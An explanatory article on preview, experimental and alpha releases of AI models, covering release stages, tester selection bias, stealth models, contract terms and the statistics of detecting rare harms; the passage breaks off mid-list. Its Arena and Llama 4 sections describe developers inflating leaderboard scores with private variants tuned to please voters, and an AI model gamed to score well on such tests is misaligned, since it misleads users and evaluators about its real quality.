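# Preview, experimental and opt-in alpha releases of AI models before general availability

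## What preview, experimental and alpha releases are

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI gave about 20 organisations that the US government had approved access to a new family of AI models called GPT-5.6 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). The models were in preview for thirteen days, until OpenAI released them to the public on 9 July (OpenAI, 2026, *GPT‑5.6*).

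A preview is a release to outside users that the developer labels as not yet final. It can be open to anyone or restricted to a short list. It comes before general availability, when the developer offers the model to all eligible customers as a finished, supported product. Other names for releases before that point include experimental, beta, alpha and trusted-tester access.

### The order of release

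A developer that took every step would let a new model out in roughly this order:

1. Use inside the company. Employees try the model on their own work, a habit that software engineers call "dogfooding".
2. Trusted testers. The developer chooses or vets a few outside people or organisations and gives them early access. A preview open only to them is a limited preview.
3. Opt-in alpha. Users ask to take part in an early test and agree to give feedback.
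4. Open preview or experimental release. Anyone eligible can try the model. If it is an experimental model, the developer may change or remove it at short notice, and it may never become a stable product.
5. Staged rollout. The developer gives a finished version to a growing share of all users, usually chosen at random.
6. General availability.

The first step is cheap and fast, but employees are not typical users. They know the product too well to be confused by things that would confuse a new user, which *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) attributes to their domain knowledge. Their jobs can also make their use unusual. Some of the people who tested GPT-5.6 inside OpenAI were AI researchers, and each active researcher used more than twice as much model output a day as at the peak for the previous model.

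So companies also have outsiders test early versions. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) cites an earlier study of Facebook's mobile apps, which found that use inside the company and feedback from alpha and beta customers were critical to the quality of releases. Microsoft gives new versions to a series of audiences, which it calls rings, before releasing them to the public. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), an interview study of teams that build products on language models, quotes an engineer who learned from the earliest ring that the new feature "was not good".

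Developers often skip or reorder these steps. GPT-5.6's announced preview lasted less than two weeks, but when the model went public, the head of a design-software company told his followers that he had been testing it "for months", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Some outsiders therefore had the model well before the preview officially began. 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI expanded the preview worldwide two days before the public release, which blurred the line between the two.

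The last two steps can also happen in the reverse order. In October 2026, OpenAI's release notes (2026) marked a later model, GPT-6.1 Terra, as generally available while it was still gradually reaching customers' accounts. One product can also carry two labels at once. When GPT-5.6 became generally available, a feature that lets several copies of it work together stayed in beta.

### Volunteers and random samples

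A staged rollout can look like a preview from outside because only a minority of users has the new model in both cases, but the two differ in how those users got it.

In an A/B test, the developer assigns users at random to the old or the new version and compares the results. Engineers often run the same comparison at the start of a staged rollout and call it a canary test. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes a canary test in which some users get the release candidate and the rest stay on the current software. Each copy of the software logs bad events, such as errors and crashes, and good ones, such as completed sign-ins. If the bad events rise or the good ones fall by more than chance would explain, the engineers block the release. Because users were assigned at random, the engineers can attribute the difference to the software.

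Engineers want to watch the counts constantly so that they can stop a bad release early, but each extra look raises the chance of mistaking random variation for a fault. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) addresses this with sequential tests, which keep the rate of false alarms under a set limit even if engineers check after every new data point.

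None of this applies to a preview, where the testers chose to join or were chosen by the developer, and know that they are testing. Suppose that 2% of preview users complain about the new model refusing reasonable requests, against 1% of people still using the old one. The new model may refuse more often, or people who sign up for previews may make stranger requests, or complain more readily because somebody asked them to. We can't tell which from the two percentages, and adding more testers of the same kind would not help. Statisticians call this error selection bias, and it arises when the people tested differ from the people the result is meant to describe. *A Large-Scale Comparative Study of Beta Testers and Standard Users* (2018) states that generalising from a test requires testers who represent the final customers as closely as possible, but that companies often take whichever testers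 they can get.

Volunteers can explain what went wrong and what they were trying to do, whereas users randomly selected for a canary test may not know they are in one and leave only logged events. A developer can also pick testers for their expertise, which makes sense if the aim is to find rare, serious faults rather than to estimate how common ordinary ones are.

Random assignment also has particular problems with AI models. Most research on staged rollouts concerns ordinary software, and *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that little formal work covers models whose data shift over time. For these models, the data change while the comparison is running, and a model that the developer retrained in response may have learned from the faulty data.

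### Why developers release early

The first reason developers give for these releases is to gather feedback. In its documentation of late 2024, Google said that it released experimental models to gather feedback, to get its latest updates to developers quickly, and to "highlight the pace of innovation happening at Google", which is advertising.

Feedback is most useful where the developer cannot easily invent the test cases itself, as with safeguards. In GPT-5.6, automatic classifiers check answers on risky subjects as the model writes them. If one flags an answer, the system can pause it while a larger model checks the conversation to determine whether to withhold it. But someone repairing a security hole may at first ask much the same questions as someone exploiting it. Hired attackers can find harmful answers that get through, but having people do real work with the model helps find harmless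 answers that are wrongly blocked. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes finding these wrongly blocked answers as part of the preview's purpose.

Limiting access also reduces the damage if the model proves dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic shared Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, only with selected partners, The Information reported. A government may also request the restriction. OpenAI said this was why it restricted GPT-5.6, and that it did not want such restrictions to become the long-term default.

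Developers also have commercial reasons for early releases, which they mention less often. Early testers generate publicity. The day before GPT-5.6 went public, Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) reported early reviewers' praise, and OpenAI's launch post carried endorsements from executives at companies that had tested the model. A company that hopes to get the next model early has some reason to praise this one. Still, one investor who had tried GPT-5.6 wrote publicly that Anthropic's competing model was better at almost every task he gave it.

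Developers also seem to use previews to announce results before a product is finished and to compete in rankings, where a preview model can hold a place like any other. OpenAI claimed a record on a test of command-line programming on the first day of GPT-5.6's restricted preview, when almost nobody could use the model. OpenAI's July tables compare GPT-5.6 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, alongside finished products. No developer quoted here gives leaderboard position as a reason for holding a preview, but that motive seems safe to infer from what they publish.

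A developer can also earn money from a preview, or at least use it to advertise the price. OpenAI published its GPT-5.6 price list on the first day of the preview, and the prices were the same at general availability.

### From alpha tests to research previews

The terms "alpha test" and "beta test" come from IBM, according to a glossary of programmers' slang hosted by the computing club Lysator. IBM put new hardware through an A-test to check whether it was feasible to build, and a B-test to show that the engineering model worked as specified. By the early 1960s, "alpha test" meant testing a single component and "beta test" meant the first test of the whole system. "Beta testing" later came to mean trying out a product on selected customers.

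The terms stayed fairly strict for a while. In his column *Windows Confidential*, the Microsoft engineer Chen recalls that alpha builds stayed inside the company and beta builds went to a small number of trusted testers. The internet loosened these limits by letting companies offer unfinished programs for anyone to download. By 1998 some companies were charging for betas, and a columnist in Redmond Channel Partner's *Just what qualifies as a "beta" these days?* complained that most betas were a way to ship a first version without the press attacking it for bugs.

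Open betas also turned out to be poor tests. *Top Twelve Tips for Running a Beta Test* (Joel on Software, 2004) warned that they attract either too many testers to yield good data or too few reports from the testers they have. It recommended making people apply, because someone who has promised to send feedback is more likely to send it. Opt-in alphas rely on the same idea.

AI developers adopted gradual release for a different reason, fear of misuse. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Unlike the staged rollouts described above, OpenAI's "staged release" increased the size of the model at each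 stage, and anyone could download each version as it came out.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains why OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months. The schedule gave OpenAI time to study each model size before publishing the next, and gave everyone else time to get used to machine-written text. Four research institutions studied the models during this period, some under a legal agreement that limited them to non-commercial use. One looked at how terrorists and extremists might use GPT-2, and another at whether people believed the disinformation it generated. OpenAI also monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse, but very little sign of anyone attempting it.

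It is debatable how reassuring that is. Solaiman and colleagues said that skilled groups, such as those working for governments, are hard to observe, and monitoring forums would probably miss them. Delaying the release also had limits, because students elsewhere built their own copies of GPT-2, and one group published a similar model.

In a staged release, the developer picks the early testers, who might fear losing access if they publish embarrassing results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the testers instead, partly to remove that fear and partly to reveal a wider range of uses.

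A model's weights (the file of learned parameters) can also leak before the developer plans to release them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts how, in 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights afterwards, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, through an API, an interface that lets other companies' programs send text to a model on OpenAI's own computers. It did not publish the model for download, which meant it could revoke access. OpenAI (2020) said it could not foresee every consequence of the technology, so it was starting with a private beta instead of general availability. It would end access for harassment and spam, and it reviewed each application before it went live, asking among other things who the end users were and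 how open-ended the application was. It also said the API would bring in revenue.

OpenAI's API beta was free and initially meant to last two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). By September, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for the API and was choosing testers from among the applicants.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview", free and open to the public with no waitlist. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) asked users to report harmful answers and mistakes by the content filter, and announced a contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits for the best feedback. It described the launch as a step in "iterative deployment", in which lessons from each release inform the next.

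Expectations for ChatGPT were low inside OpenAI, which released it as a "research preview". Willison (2023) quotes reporting by *The Atlantic* that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise that it had launched. Others bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It reached a million users in five days, so the preview was being tested by a mass audience.

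### System cards

When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Some call it a model card, though model cards are often shorter. GPT-3 had a model card in 2020, and OpenAI referred readers to it for information on the model's biases. A system card for a powerful model today may also report whether the model can help with serious hacking or biological weapons, and how well its safeguards hold up when testers attack them. The card may be the main evidence available to outsiders who cannot run such tests.

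The timing of a system card matters. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 on the first day of the restricted preview, but waited until general availability to release an updated card and a fuller set of evaluation results. Calling a release a "preview" does not commit a developer to publishing even that much. A developer could argue that an unfinished model does not need a full report, and a critic could reply that the people using it face the same risks whatever the label.

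Every release of this kind therefore raises two questions. The first is whether early users, who volunteer or whom the developer picks, run into the same problems that a mass audience will. The second is whether a preview label changes what the developer must test and publish about safety.

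## Choosing a channel and its terms

A developer that wants outsiders to try an unfinished model has to decide who can use it, whether to release it under the developer's own name, and what to promise users.

Some developers preview models without attaching their name. On Arena, a site formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, anyone can type a prompt, get answers from two unidentified models and vote for the better one. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site normally reveals the models' names after the vote, but lists unreleased models under codenames. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers reach models from many companies through one API, users choose an unnamed model deliberately and often use it for real work.

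An open experimental endpoint is simpler. The developer adds the model to its normal API under a separate model name and lets any customer call it. In November 2024, Google offered its experimental Gemini models to all users this way and invited comments on its developer forum.

Opt-in programmes require a little more commitment. To test Google Cloud products before general availability, a customer applies and Google decides whether to accept. In Google Workspace, the company's office software, an administrator turns early AI features on or off for an organisation, so employees may get features they didn't ask for.

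The most restricted channel is an invitation-only, or limited, preview. In October 2026, Google Cloud opened one for three OpenAI models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026), approved customers could use the models for development and internal testing, but not in live products. Developers use stricter versions of this channel for models with dangerous capabilities.

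| Channel | Who can join | What the developer learns | How fast it can end access | Cost in secrecy and reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model on a comparison site | Anyone, but users cannot choose which model they get | Votes against rival models, and the conversations | At any point in the test | Low if the model does badly, since few people know whose it is; high if it turns out to differ from the released model |
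| Unnamed model on a marketplace | Anyone with an account | Large volumes of real prompts and answers, much of it programming | At any time, with or without notice | Testers often guess the developer; businesses may distrust an unknown company with their data |
| Open experimental endpoint | Any customer of the API | Forum posts and usage data | Without notice for an experimental model; after at least two weeks for a Google preview | No secrecy, and faults appear under the developer's name |
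| Opt-in programme | Organisations that apply, or whose administrator turns it on | Comments, surveys, recorded sessions, test data | At any time, in Google Cloud's case | Confidentiality terms give some secrecy, but it weakens as the programme grows |
| Invitation-only preview | Customers the developer approves | Detailed reports from a few organisations | As soon as the programme's terms allow | Easiest to keep quiet, but outsiders cannot check the developer's claims |

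Developers can end access quickly in all of these channels because, as with GPT-3, users never download the model. The channels differ much more in the feedback they provide. An Arena vote records which of two answers someone preferred, but not whether the code in that answer still worked a week later.

### Unnamed models on OpenRouter

OpenRouter calls its unnamed models "stealth models" and lists many of them under names ending in "Alpha". Under OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), access is free for a limited period, and users provide their content in return. If a model's listing discloses that the developer will train on prompts, the developer logs and keeps everything the user sends. OpenRouter replaces each user's identity with a scrambled identifier but passes on any personal data in the prompt.

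Users must also agree not to publish "confidential technical information regarding the performance" of these models. It is unclear what counts as confidential when anyone can run the model, and testers post scores within days.

The main argument for hiding the name is that testers will judge the model and not the brand, but the name is hard to hide. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an unreleased model on OpenRouter under the names Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha. Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025) quotes a participant who recalled having about 24 hours to remove clues. The team disguised the format of error messages and changed the message IDs. Some testers still identified the provider from how the model called outside tools and split text into tokens, the chunks of a few characters that language models process.

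Testers can also misidentify the developer of an anonymous model, and may then judge the model by another company's brand. When a model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March 2026, many people took it for the next model from the Chinese startup DeepSeek. A week later the smartphone and electric car maker Xiaomi revealed that the model was its own, according to RTHK's *Xiaomi admits being behind mystery AI model 'ambush'* (2026). Hunter Alpha processed more than 160 billion tokens within days of its release. Much of that came from programming tools and AI agents, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis (2026), so the test was very large but covered a narrow range of uses.

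When Ox Alpha appeared on 20 August 2026, testers again tried to identify its developer. One programmer had built a tool that sends nine test requests to an unidentified model and compares the responses with those of known models. SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) reported that Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on six of the nine. The programmer warned that a match proves only that the models share infrastructure, and other testers suspected Xiaomi or Microsoft. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026) now identifies the model as Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash.

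Ox Alpha's first scores were less accurate. In one developer's test of ten programming tasks, it scored above 80%, compared with 65% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the developer warned that the sample was small. On the full set of tasks, Ox Alpha scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol at a middle setting.

Users also struggled to find out what happened to their prompts. According to OpenRouter's listing, the developer kept them but did not train on them, while OpenCode, a programming tool that offered the same model, advertised that its unnamed provider kept nothing. The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers* pointed out that European data protection law requires a contract with a named processor, which a business cannot have with an anonymous one. Anonymity was also a problem for American companies, because the US Commerce Department had put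 Z.ai on a trade restriction list in January 2025 under its former name, Zhipu AI. Some businesses may have sent their code to a company they would have avoided if they had known its name.

### Private variants on Arena

A developer that tests an unreleased model on Arena gets the results privately. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model stays on the site until it has enough votes for a stable rating (at least 1,000, usually more) or until the developer withdraws it. The developer can test several variants and choose which one to release. Once Arena begins testing a model that is already public, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score.

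In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that private testing lets developers inflate their leaderboard scores. They traced 27 private variants to Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google in the first three months of 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

Arena calculates scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates how strong each competitor is from who beat whom. On Arena's scale, a lead of 100 points means that voters prefer the stronger model about 64% of the time. Every score also contains some random error, because it rests on a limited number of votes. Suppose that a developer tests *N* variants of about the same quality and publishes only the best result. If β̂ₖ is the measured score of variant *k*, then on average

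E[max(β̂₁, β̂₂, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ]

In other words, the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, even if all the variants are equally good.

To check this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice without telling Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

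Arena's *Our response* disputed the size of the effect. The margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the gap between them is no more than chance would produce. Arena estimated that private testing adds around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this boost shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It also objected that the simulation by Singh and colleagues depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. The simulated gains they report are indeed hard to reconcile, with about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

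A developer that publishes the higher of two scores is exploiting exactly this kind of chance difference, so the overlapping margins do not refute the argument. But Arena is right that new votes gradually remove this advantage. Testing many variants also lets a developer find the one Arena's voters like best, and new votes do not remove that advantage. Arena considers this good because it helps developers identify their best model. That seems right only if Arena's voters want the same things as the model's eventual users.

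Developers who test more variants also collect more data. Singh and colleagues found that going from one variant to three raised the share of prompts collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the result does not show what would happen on Arena itself.

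Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. Arena's 2026 rules include neither measure, but they mark a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its public release.

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

One of Meta's test models caused a bigger dispute. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, as the site was then called, for "an experimental chat version". The score put Meta second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the model that people could download was a different one. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users quickly noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers of the leaderboard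 version.

LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. It said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The downloadable version ranked below several older models when LMArena tested it.

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the name of Meta's Llama 4 model on LMArena included "Experimental", and that the site's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. The label was only a partial disclosure, because Meta did not explain that the score belonged to a model nobody could download. Many users seem to have taken "experimental" to mean an early version of the product, when the model was a separate one tuned to please voters.

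Arena now requires a developer that wants a leaderboard score before launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and to make that model public within two weeks. If the two models differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the released model.

### What Google's labels mean

Google defines its labels more fully than Meta did, although it has changed the definitions several times. As of July 2026, Google sorted the Gemini models on its API into four kinds of version:

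- **Stable:** a specific model that usually does not change. Google recommends these for most production use.
- **Preview:** a model that "may be used for production". Google usually charges for it, may limit how many requests customers can send, and gives at least two weeks' notice before retiring it.
- **Latest:** a name that always points to the newest release of a given type of model, which can be stable, preview or experimental. Google emails customers two weeks before it changes the model behind the name.
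- **Experimental:** a model that is typically unsuitable for production, with tighter limits on requests. Google may change or withdraw it.

A customer who chooses "latest" can therefore end up using a preview they didn't ask for if they miss the email. The equivalent label in 2025, "latest stable", avoided this problem.

Google's rules for previews used to be much stricter. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) prohibited production use of anything labelled "Preview". In November 2024 its documentation also described experimental models as "not for production use" and warned that Google could swap one for another without notice. By September 2025, Google's *Gemini models* said only that both kinds "may not be suitable for production use". Less than a year later, Google was explicitly allowing customers to build products on previews.

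One likely reason is that customers who wanted Google's newest models had little choice but to use a preview. In July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was still a preview. Only one model in Google's list, a music generator, was still labelled experimental.

The two weeks' notice matters because early models can change often. A customer who started with the experimental model of 14 November 2024 and followed Google's list of replacements would have moved to a second experimental model, then to an experimental Gemini 2.0 Pro, then to a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and finally to a stable version in June 2025.

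Google can also change a label without changing anything else. On 22 July 2026 it renamed Workspace's early-access programme from Gemini Alpha to Gemini Beta. In *Gemini Alpha is now Gemini Beta* (2026), Google said the new name better reflected the scale and quality of the features, but that this was "solely a branding change". Administrators' settings, privacy terms and prices stayed the same. Customers therefore could not take the word "beta" as new assurance that Google had tested a feature more thoroughly.

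### What customers give up

Contract terms vary less than the labels do. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) apply the same conditions to alpha, preview, early-access and beta services. OpenAI provides them "as-is" and does not promise that they will be free of errors, keep customers' data secure or ever reach general availability. It also excludes them from its indemnity, which normally protects API customers, with some exceptions, against claims that a model's output infringes somebody's intellectual property.

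OpenAI's January 2026 business terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, exclude all liability for beta services. A 2025 OpenAI services agreement let customers cancel if an update made the service materially worse, but not if the update was to a beta feature.

Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also exclude any indemnity for beta services. They limit Anthropic's liability to $1,000 or the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is less, so a customer who paid no fees in that period could recover nothing. Like Google, Anthropic has softened its warning about production use. In May 2025 its terms described beta services as "not suitable" for production, but the current wording is "may not be suitable".

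Google Cloud's agreement for testers reverses the usual indemnity by requiring the customer to cover Google's losses if the customer's use of a test product leads to a legal claim. Google offers no technical support or guarantee of service, and can suspend a tester at any time. For customers outside the European Economic Area and Switzerland, the only remedy is to leave the programme.

Preview terms may also limit how customers can use a model. In April 2026, Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2026) restricted these products to evaluation and testing by default. Customers could not use them commercially or show their output to third parties. Google exempted 12 named models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, when customers accessed them through its main AI platform, so customers had to check the list to know whether the restrictions applied to a particular model.

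The label also does not determine whether a developer can train on customers' prompts. Under Google's 2024 API terms, that depended mainly on payment. Google did not use paying customers' prompts to improve its products, but it could use prompts from free services to develop its machine learning, and human reviewers could read them. Customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK got the paid terms whether or not they paid. Under those rules, charging for a preview would bring in money but give Google less data to learn from.

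Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* prohibit it from training on customers' content, and the beta clause does not change that. Customers can allow training by turning on a separate data-sharing setting. Google Cloud promised not to train on prompts or answers for the OpenAI models in its October preview. But its general agreement for testers lets Google use the data they submit, including personal data, to "develop and improve" the test product and other products used with it. This could plausibly include training, though the agreement does not mention it. Google does not have to delete the data until the customer's main contract ends. Government customers may use only test data unless Google authorises otherwise.

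The same agreement treats testers' data and feedback as confidential, but it also requires testers to protect anything Google discloses that would normally count as confidential. That might well include the faults of an unreleased product, so a tester who finds one has reason to ask a lawyer before publishing it.

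## How many testers it takes to see a rare problem

Volunteer testers differ from the public, but even a group that matched the later audience in every way could miss a problem because it was too small. Rarer problems take more use to detect.

Testing is easiest to count in turns, each made up of one user message and the model's reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a pre-release forecast of how often GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the GPT-5.6 models, would break OpenAI's content rules. For harassment, the forecast was about 8.6 violations per 100,000 turns.

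### Seeing a problem once

If a problem occurs in a fraction *p* of turns, the chance that any one turn is free of it is 1 − *p*. If the turns are independent of each other, the chance that *n* turns are all free of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one case is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For harassment, *p* is 0.000086. A preview of 1,000 turns would have about an 8% chance of producing at least one case, and a preview of 10,000 turns about 58%. A 95% chance would require about 35,000 turns.

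A shortcut gives the last figure. A 95% chance of seeing a case means a 5% chance of seeing none, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *n* ≈ 3/*p*.

The same equation also shows how common a problem could still be when testers haven't seen it. After *n* uses without a case, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no cases in *n* uses. So 3,000 turns without a case are decent evidence that a problem affects fewer than 1 turn in 1,000, but very little evidence about whether it affects 1 in 10,000.

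Drug regulators require this calculation when a suspected side effect never appears in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety. The review also warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is if people read 3/*n* as an estimate of the rate instead of an upper bound.

These calculations assume that somebody notices every case. Suppose instead that the developer relies on testers' reports, and that testers report 1 case in 100. The rate of *reported* harassment is then 0.086 per 100,000 turns, and it takes about 3.5 million turns to have a 95% chance of receiving at least one report. If 35,000 turns produced no reports, the true rate could still be almost 0.9%, which is 100 times OpenAI's forecast. The 1-in-100 figure is hypothetical, and the real one is usually unknown.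 For much the same reason, guidance described in the drug-safety review advises against estimating how common a side effect is from voluntary reports.

### Noticing a change in the rate

A developer often knows that a problem exists and wants to find out whether the new model has made it worse. This takes far more data. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% of turns with the previous model, GPT-5.5, to 0.07% with GPT-5.6 Sol. To detect a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂ by giving each model to a separate group, the number of turns needed in each group is roughly

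n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real (the power). With rates of 0.05% and 0.07%, *n* is about 235,000 turns per group. On average, the old model would produce about 118 cases in that many turns and the new one about 165.

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, large changes take far fewer turns to detect. Detecting a doubling from 0.05% to 0.1% would take about 47,000 turns per group.

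For its own comparison, OpenAI accepted a 10% risk of false alarms instead of 5%, which lowers the requirement to about 185,000. It also tested many categories without correcting for the number of tests. At that threshold, about one in ten unchanged categories would still appear to have changed. The rise in sexual content may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than if OpenAI had tested only that category.

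Both groups also need to be using their models at the same time. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), studied how often ChatGPT misbehaved under several successive models. For many kinds of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed when OpenAI introduced the next. Changes that OpenAI made to the models' instructions during that time probably caused some of this variation. Still, a developer that compares two weeks of preview with the month before could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new model.

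### Many turns from few testers

The formulas so far treat every turn as independent, but 100 turns from one tester are less likely to reveal a rare problem than one turn from each of 100 testers. Someone who uses a model to tidy spreadsheets may send thousands of messages without ever creating a situation in which it could harass anyone.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which the required sample grows:

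1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of turns per tester, and ρ (rho) measures how alike one tester's turns are. If ρ is 0, the turns are independent. If ρ is 1, each tester's turns are all the same, so turns after the first add nothing.

Even a small ρ can greatly increase the number of turns needed. Suppose that 1 tester in 100 has conversations that produce disallowed sexual content in 5% of turns, and the other 99 never see any. The overall rate is still 0.05%, and ρ is about 0.05. If each tester contributes 100 turns, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about 6. Each group then needs roughly 1.4 million turns instead of 235,000, from 14,000 testers.

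Asking the existing testers to use the model more would not solve this, because *k* testers can never provide more than *k*/ρ effectively independent turns. If 2,350 testers sent 100 messages each, their 235,000 turns would be worth only about 40,000 independent ones, and no number of further messages would raise that above 47,000. The limit is much lower when the testers are organisations. Even if ρ within each organisation were only 0.01, the 20 that first received GPT-5.6 could never provide more than 2,000 independent turns.

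These values of ρ are illustrative. A developer could estimate the real ones from an earlier model's logs, and they will differ between problems. A date-formatting fault would probably be spread fairly evenly across testers. Problems that depend on who the user is, or on what state they are in, will be concentrated in a few people.

### Users in crisis

Mental health crises among ChatGPT users are an example of this second kind of problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how often signs of a crisis appear, with separate rates for users and for messages. Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, noted that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. Multiplying the user rates by that figure gives an estimate of how many people show such signs each week,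 and the formula above gives the number of testers needed for a 95% chance that at least one of them does in a given week.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages | Testers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 4,300 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 2,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 2,000 |

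(The share of messages for suicide uses a wider definition, which includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.)

In a given week, more than half a million people in the full audience show signs of psychosis or mania, but a preview with 1,000 testers would have about an even chance of including anyone who does.

Even if the cohort includes such a person, the model may not reply badly to them. If it replied badly to one in ten of the people with signs of psychosis or mania, a developer would need about 43,000 testers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad reply in a week. Someone would then have to recognise the reply as bad. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge replies to conversations like these agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

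Rare events are also hard to detect automatically, a problem OpenAI compares to testing for a rare disease. Suppose that 100 messages in a million show signs of psychosis, and that a classifier catches all of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about 1,100 messages, of which about 1,000 would be false alarms. A small change in the classifier can therefore change the estimated rate a lot, and OpenAI warned that its figures might change materially as its methods improved.

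Because these conversations are so rare, OpenAI also tests its models before release on conversations chosen to be difficult. On one set of more than 1,000 mental health conversations, automatic graders found that an updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 92% of cases, up from 27% for the previous version. Testing on hard cases doesn't require a huge group of testers, but the results can't be used to estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

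### Problems that take months

A larger cohort does not help if the preview ends before a problem has time to develop. The rule of three assumes that the chance of a problem is the same at every use. A problem that takes three months to develop will not appear in a two-week preview, so a clean result puts an upper limit only on the rate of problems in the first two weeks.

Emotional reliance is an obvious example of a problem that could take longer to develop than a preview lasts. OpenAI defines concerning reliance by signs that a user is attached to the model at the expense of relationships, obligations or their own well-being. GPT-5.6's preview lasted thirteen days, which seems too short for a new model to cause much of this. Testers might show signs of attachment in that time, but many of them would have formed it with an earlier model.

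Medical researchers have the same problem with short trials. When a study finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007) recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they studied for how long. More patients can't make up for a study that is too short. A million people who test a model for two weeks and 40,000 who test it for a year provide about the same total testing time, but only the smaller group could reveal an effect that appears after six months.

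### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's forecast of 8.6 harassment violations did not come from testers. It came from deployment simulation, which replays past conversations with the new model. As Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, describe it, the method has five steps:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with an earlier model, strips out identifying details, and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
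2. The new model writes a reply to that message. Everything before it stays as it was, including the earlier model's replies.
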